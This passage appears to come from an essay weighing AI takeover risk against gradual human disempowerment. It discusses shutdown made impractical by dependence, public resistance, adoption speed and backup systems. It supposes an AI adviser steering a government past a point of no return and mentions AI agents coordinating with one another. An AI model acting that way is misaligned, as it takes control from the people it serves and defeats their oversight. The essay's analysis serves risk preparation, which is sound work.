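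Mowshowitz also expects the danger of takeover to come first but doesn't think surviving it would be enough. In "Phase 1", developers have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, "Phase 2" begins, and people have to keep control of the future while AI outcompetes them at almost everything. He knows of no good plan for this. He also quotes the AI researcher Davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult, but thought an irrecoverable loss of control through economic competition or psychological manipulation could be only one to five years away. These are guesses, but they expose a weakness in Davidson's argument. People have to respond before the point of no return, which may come well before they notice any serious harm.

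Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Davidson that wealth doesn't guarantee cultural influence, because culture largely determines what people want to buy. For example, he said, anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing political discussion in the United States, though the people behind them have almost no money. He also doubted that formal authority protects anyone. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them.

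Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. On this reading, the example looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss. It is good evidence that formal ownership can become meaningless, but it does little to show that owners would fail to notice.

Another of the paper's authors was most worried that people would come to believe it was good to hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that competition could push culture this way even if people kept their money, but he remained much less worried about this than about AI that deliberately seeks power. His concession still matters for the time available to prepare, because a minister who trusts AI on everything may hand over important decisions while nearly everyone still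 has a job.

This kind of trust could also make a takeover easier. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization may keep the legal right and the physical ability to shut down an AI system but find it very hard to use them because it has no workable alternative. Suppose a finance ministry has relied on AI to manage its payments for two years, and the staff who once did this work have left. If the ministry learned that the AI might be dangerous, it would have to choose between leaving the system on and failing to pay pensions.

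Duvenaud told Wiblin that he thinks a combination of this kind is most likely. He expects gradual disempowerment to be partly under way before developers fail at alignment or a much faster takeover happens. He also thinks that safety research on sudden loss of control is still badly underfunded in absolute terms, even though he co-wrote the standard paper on the gradual route.

If an AI takeover becomes feasible before AI replaces most workers, Davidson is probably right that preventing a takeover is more urgent than preventing gradual disempowerment. People would still have most of their economic leverage at that point, and if they avoided a takeover, they could use it against gradual disempowerment later. If AI replaces most workers first, waiting to address gradual disempowerment is much riskier, because people would lose that leverage before a takeover was possible. In both cases, how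 far officials rely on AI is already worth attention, because it could contribute to either a takeover or gradual disempowerment.

### Resistance before jobs disappear

Many accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that society would put up little resistance. In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička argues that this is unlikely. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but omit feedback that would slow it. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects people who make their living from AI to defend it, which could lead to serious conflict.

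Resistance to AI could begin before AI displaces many workers. Jedlička calls this possibility a *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, such as an intelligence explosion. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If enough people believed that AI was about to transform the world, they could force governments to restrict it years before that happened.

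Such a reaction could provide the warning that unemployment would not, but nobody can count on it. Jedlička says its timing is very hard to predict and a government might suppress it. He offers his historical examples only as illustrations and acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had a short-lived effect. He also accepts that takeover attempts could happen regardless of public debate.

Resistance could lengthen the window if it only kept firms from using AI, or shorten it if it only slowed the research that leads to takeover capability. The result could also differ between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, so people might still run one economy after AI had largely taken over another.

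### Faster or slower adoption

Governments can influence how quickly AI spreads, but it isn't obvious whether faster or slower adoption is safer. Faster adoption would show more people what AI can do and give them practice in managing it. It would also spread defensive tools, and Chan and colleagues suggest that wider access to advanced AI could help keep any one company or state from becoming too powerful. But it would also increase dependence on AI. Slower adoption would keep people in their jobs and preserve their ability to manage without AI, but it could leave them unprepared for much longer.

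Faster adoption can shorten the window without delaying the point at which a takeover becomes feasible, so a shorter window isn't safer in itself. Fast adoption may warn people through mass displacement of workers, while slow adoption leaves them able to switch AI off with tolerable disruption. A government that sped up adoption just to shorten the window would give up that ability and gain no extra time.

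Slowing the development of AI would do more for preparation than slowing its adoption. If AI became capable of a takeover three years later, people would have three more years to prepare. Slowing development may also be easier to arrange, since only a few companies can build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz argues that restraining deployment would require far more intrusive rules than restraining development, because every firm and government that could benefit from AI would have a reason to break them. But the companies building the most advanced models are racing each other, and a slowdown would require them and their governments to agree.

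Governments could also treat different uses of AI differently. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests trying to avoid it by speeding up changes that contribute little to superintelligence, such as tools that help people coordinate. Governments should probably start earliest on defenses that require physical work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while someone has to manufacture each vaccine and give it to a patient. In cybersecurity, by contrast, AI could speed up attack and defense by similar amounts.

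How organizations use AI partly determines how much they depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. For example, a hospital could use AI for all its bookings but run one day each quarter without it. This would cost some money and annoy the staff, but the hospital would know it could turn the system off. Competition discourages such precautions because backup staff raise a firm's costs. Regulators would therefore probably have to require the precautions for essential services.

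Precautions like these don't require confidence that a takeover is likely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, but recommends more research and better measurement to make both overreaction and inaction less likely. Governments currently differ in the dangers they look for. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its work, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

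The most difficult decision is whether governments should use AI for advice. A minister with a good AI adviser might recognize the danger much sooner than one who relied on monthly employment figures. But the adviser's access could also let it bring about a point of no return while people still did nearly all the work. Consulting systems from several developers would reduce this risk, provided the systems really were different and didn't coordinate with one another the way the agents at OpenAI did. The minister would also need some human advisers who could still do the analysis themselves.
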